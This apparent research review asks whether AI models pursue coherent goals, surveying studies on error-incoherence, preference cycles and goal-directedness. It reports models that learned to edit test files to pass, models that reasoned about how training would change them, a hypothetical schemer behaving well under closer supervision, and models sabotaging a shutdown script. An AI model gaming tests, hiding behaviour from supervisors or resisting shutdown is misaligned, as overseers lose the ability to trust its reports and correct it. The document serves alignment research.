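Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks with automatic tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then applied their method using documents that never mentioned editing tests. On short programming problems, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, so gpt-oss-120b had learned something much more general than how to edit tests. Redwood Research had noticed more explicit reasoning about reward in that model before it had these measurements.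 Similar training can apparently produce a strong general motive in one model and a much weaker one in another.

Cheating can also lead to other kinds of bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that training on obvious reward hacks made models behave worse on unrelated prompts. The bad behaviour does not always spread to every setting. For example, researchers at Anthropic have produced a model that tries to cheat in coding tasks but behaves well in ordinary conversation. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that common remedies can leave the bad behaviour in place but hidden until a particular context triggers it.

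Cheating spread from the context where it was reinforced to others, which is evidence against completely separate habits. This does not require a single aim, since several motives could share a circuit that training has altered. If a model cheats only in code, that is better evidence for a motive tied to one context. Even then, a schemer might behave well in conversation because it expects closer supervision there. To distinguish a local motive from scheming, researchers would need to change what the model believes about supervision in each context.

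### Reasoning about future training

The simplest reward-seekers care only about the current episode, but some models have reasoned about how training will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026) found this in transcripts of the language model GLM-5.3, which they read for Apollo Research and described in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The model sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the tasks did not mention training.

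Strategic scheming requires this kind of reasoning, since an AI that wants to protect its goals from training has to consider how training would change them. But GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. The transcripts establish that the model can connect its present actions with its future motives. It may not have one stable long-term aim, though, since it reasoned this way only occasionally and might protect different values in different contexts. Its written reasoning also may not have determined its actions.

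Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour developed during reinforcement learning from reward-seeking and from metagaming, which is reasoning about the test or training process instead of the task. OpenAI observed elaborate metagaming in its own models by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, sometimes so tangled that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model might correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obedience to dangerous instructions. A reward-seeker with such mistaken beliefs could look inconsistent even if it had only one aim.

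OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* includes some cases that are harder to explain as reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes asked for its output to be left out of training or to receive a negative reward. An AI that cared only about its current reward would have no reason to ask for less of it. In other cases, the model considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. Concern about its future behaviour seems to have been one of several motives and to have varied in strength from case to case.

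## Do more capable models behave more as if they had a single goal?

A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same mistakes, while a model with conflicting motives, or no goal at all, may make a different mistake on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how AI systems fail as they become more capable. They gave models the same tasks many times and measured how much of the error repeated across attempts.

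### Bias and variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Together they make up the whole error:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the total variance across a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if every attempt at a question makes the same error, and 1 if the attempts vary but their average is right.

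Suppose a coding agent attempts a task ten times, and three automatic tests check each attempt. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is always 1.

| Test | Attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total variance is 0.25 and the total error is 1.5, so error-incoherence is about 0.17. It is low because most of the error comes from test C, which the agent always fails. Halving both bias² and variance would leave error-incoherence unchanged, because it is the share of error that comes from variance.

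Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 open models (up to 32 billion weights), all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 attempts. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

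### Longer reasoning

In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about longer and on coding tasks that took more actions. Sonnet 4 answered one question about its own disconnection differently in nearly every attempt. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes than the smaller ones, but their error-incoherence rose with reasoning length at almost the same rate.

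Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

Critics suggested that this scatter could come from the question rather than from a model losing track of its aim, since a long argument can support almost any of the possible answers, while a short one may plausibly support only one or two. An attempt may also run long because the model is already confused. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to cause scattered errors by itself.

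Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, because averaging shrinks variance but not bias. If bias² and variance are both 0.2, error-incoherence is 0.5. Averaging four independent answers cuts variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence to 0.2. An agent that acts in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

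### Larger models

To study the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers also trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. The transformers learned to predict each step, then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points using only their own predictions. Larger transformers finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the error.

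Hägele and colleagues conclude that these transformers learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. Critics replied that the small transformers were bad at imitation, so their bias reflected a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. The training data also contained only one objective, so unlike the CoinRun agent, the transformers had no equally rewarded alternative to learn.

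A third piece of evidence is a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are a few people's impressions, and a large company may seem incoherent simply because it pursues more goals than an insect does.

### A measure that rises with accuracy

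Error-incoherence is hard to compare between models of different ability because, on a single test, it equals the success rate. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is p. An agent that improves from 50% to 95% therefore seems almost twice as incoherent, even though its results vary much less.

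Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. There, error-incoherence is approximately

(1 − p_m) / (1 − p_g)

where p_m is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer and p_g is the share that give the correct one. If the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the ratio is 1, however rarely the model slips. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the right one once, scores 0.125.

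The table applies this formula to two imaginary models that each answer ten questions many times.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 6 | 1 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 4, each 80% of the time | 9, each 95% of the time |
| Wrong answers | 68% | 14.5% |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 8% | 4.5% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.12 | 0.31 |

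The larger model is more accurate and changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is higher because it has fewer consistent mistakes.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures of inconsistency, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, so the largest models were more consistent overall. Error-incoherence still rose in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, meaning that a larger share of the largest models' remaining errors was scattered.

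This criticism weakens the result about size more than the result about reasoning length. The shorter and longer attempts at each question were about equally accurate, so a difference in accuracy can't easily explain why the longer ones were more scattered.

### Random errors and hidden goals

A model can also make scattered errors and still have a goal. A chess player who sometimes blunders still wants to win, and a perfect poker player varies how she plays the same hand because predictable play is easier to beat. But a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero and may have no goal.

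Critics worried most about schemers. The researchers replied that a schemer's failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. That would be true once the schemer acted on its goal, but while it was still behaving well, its only errors might be ordinary slips, which would make its error-incoherence high. High error-incoherence on standard tests therefore can't rule out scheming.

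The paper suggests that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics said this went well beyond the results about size. In Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. The researchers answered that error-incoherence rose with intelligence or size in the survey and the optimizer experiment, but these are the settings least like the models in question.

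Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post about the work. It now reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and they describe the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding. They also clarified that the measure applies only to errors, not to how consistent a model is when it succeeds.

### Contradictions in newer models

A coherent model can reasonably vary its answers when the question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues give the example of models that sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of problems. The sabotage looked like self-preservation, but it largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.

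They therefore wrote 175 short questions on which a coherent model should have a settled position, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into incompatible positions. If p_k is the share of answers in position k, the effective number of positions is

e^H, where H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

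This measure is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they divide evenly between two positions. The 16 standard models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. Each model took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Models fine-tuned on narrow data contradicted themselves much more. One trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions, and when asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers. Another, trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. This looks more like an association that spread to unrelated questions than a stable persona.

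Two other models had learned to give politically slanted answers about economics. When Graham and colleagues mixed an equal number of ordinary examples into the training data, these models became as consistent as the original. This suggests that narrow training can make behaviour less coherent and that more varied data can prevent this, but the researchers ran only a few trials.

The standard models' good results are weaker evidence of a single goal. Developers train models to answer many such questions in a particular way, so a model could be consistent because it learned a separate response to each kind of question. Graham and colleagues accept that a low score does not show that a model is coherent in general.

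### Preferences that fit a single scale

Another approach is to test whether a model's choices are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1%.

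The researchers then gave each outcome x a utility with an average of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x). The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better, and decoders could also read the utilities more accurately from their internal activity. When they answered open questions in their own words, the largest models picked the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

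These were mostly statements about imaginary outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between real tasks and then start the one they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles. The preferences were varied. Models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These could be separate tastes that happen to be stable, which is compatible with a kludge of motivations.

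Other tests found less coherence. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the options in controlled ways and concluded that earlier work may have overstated how coherent models are. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. According to Graham and colleagues' summary of the results, models at every level of capability often didn't. Models were less incoherent when they had time to reason, much as larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence.

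### Several orderings in one model

Cycles can come from mixing consistent rankings, even without random noise. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings with equal probability: A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B. Each ranking is consistent, but overall the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. The same thing can happen when a group votes.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this pattern in seven open models. The models compared jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In nearly every case, a single ranking with random noise could not explain the inconsistencies in the models' choices. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better.

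The effective number of rankings for the car dilemmas was 1.0 in Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 in DeepSeek-R1 14B. But Gemma 4 31B had about 3.1 for jokes, so a model that seems to follow a single ranking in one area can follow several in another.

Some models' answers about half-lives also took several rankings to describe, though each of those questions has a correct answer. Those rankings probably reflect different ways of guessing rather than different values. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, not that they found these rankings inside the networks.

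Even consistent preferences may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that offering models outcomes they had ranked highly did not improve their work, although other cues in the prompt did affect its quality. A model's ranking can therefore be stable when it answers questions about its preferences without being a goal that guides its other behaviour.

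### How hard does a model try?

A model can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

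In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. If a model could average 17 by using its abilities fully but averages only 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

The researchers estimated each model's abilities from separate subtasks. The model could measure a block any number of times. Each measurement had a typical error of 10%, and averaging four would halve the error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once.

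Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait, but their rankings were not strongly related to their abilities. Telling a model to try hard helped only a little. The tests covered eight models from spring 2025 or earlier and left out reasoning models, so they don't show whether current models are more goal-directed.

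A model may score low because it fails to combine skills that it can use separately, or because another motive, such as keeping its answers short, competes with the task. Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully models pursue a goal stated in the prompt, so a model could score highly and have no lasting goal of its own.

### Why behaviour is not enough

If the warehouse robot always fetches the right parcel, it may have a route-finder or a separate rule for every case the testers tried. Success in new situations makes separate rules less plausible, but still possible. Suppose a parcel can be on any of 400 squares, and any one of the other 399 can be blocked. A robot with a separate rule for each case would need 159,600 rules, while one route-finder could handle them all. Success on a random sample of these cases would be good evidence against separate rules if the network is small,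 but much weaker evidence if it has billions of weights.

The intermediate possibilities are even harder to exclude. A few well-tuned heuristics, such as "move toward the parcel" and "follow the wall when blocked", might cover almost every case. Consistent preferences don't exclude heuristics either. A model that always chooses the option that mentions the larger number would never have cyclic preferences, but it wouldn't need to represent the outcome of either option.

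Finding a network's goal by looking inside it is also difficult because different networks can pursue the same goal with different internal mechanisms, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They also cite research on mice in which brain activity tracked progress through a task without explicitly representing the goal.

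These difficulties matter less for tests within one network, such as the experiments that changed a Sokoban agent's plan. A similar test of a goal would change the outcome represented in the network and leave the rest of the situation the same.

Even if replacing the robot's signal for shelf 7 with the signal for shelf 12 sends it to shelf 12, the signal might only select a stored list of moves. To rule this out, the researchers would also have to start the robot in unfamiliar places and block its usual routes. A robot that still reached shelf 12 would be choosing its moves by where they led. Random changes of the same size should not send the robot to shelf 12, and disabling the signal should impair its choice of destination but not its ability to move.

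A language model with a single goal would have to pursue the same outcome across different kinds of tasks, such as writing code, answering questions and using tools. If changing one internal representation appropriately redirected its behavior in all of them, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared goal than consistent answers are. Motives specific to each kind of task would be more likely if each kind needed a separate change.

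As with planning, linking the result to optimization pressure would require comparing networks that differ in only one training condition. Comparisons by capability rarely do this, because more capable models usually differ from less capable ones in both data and training.
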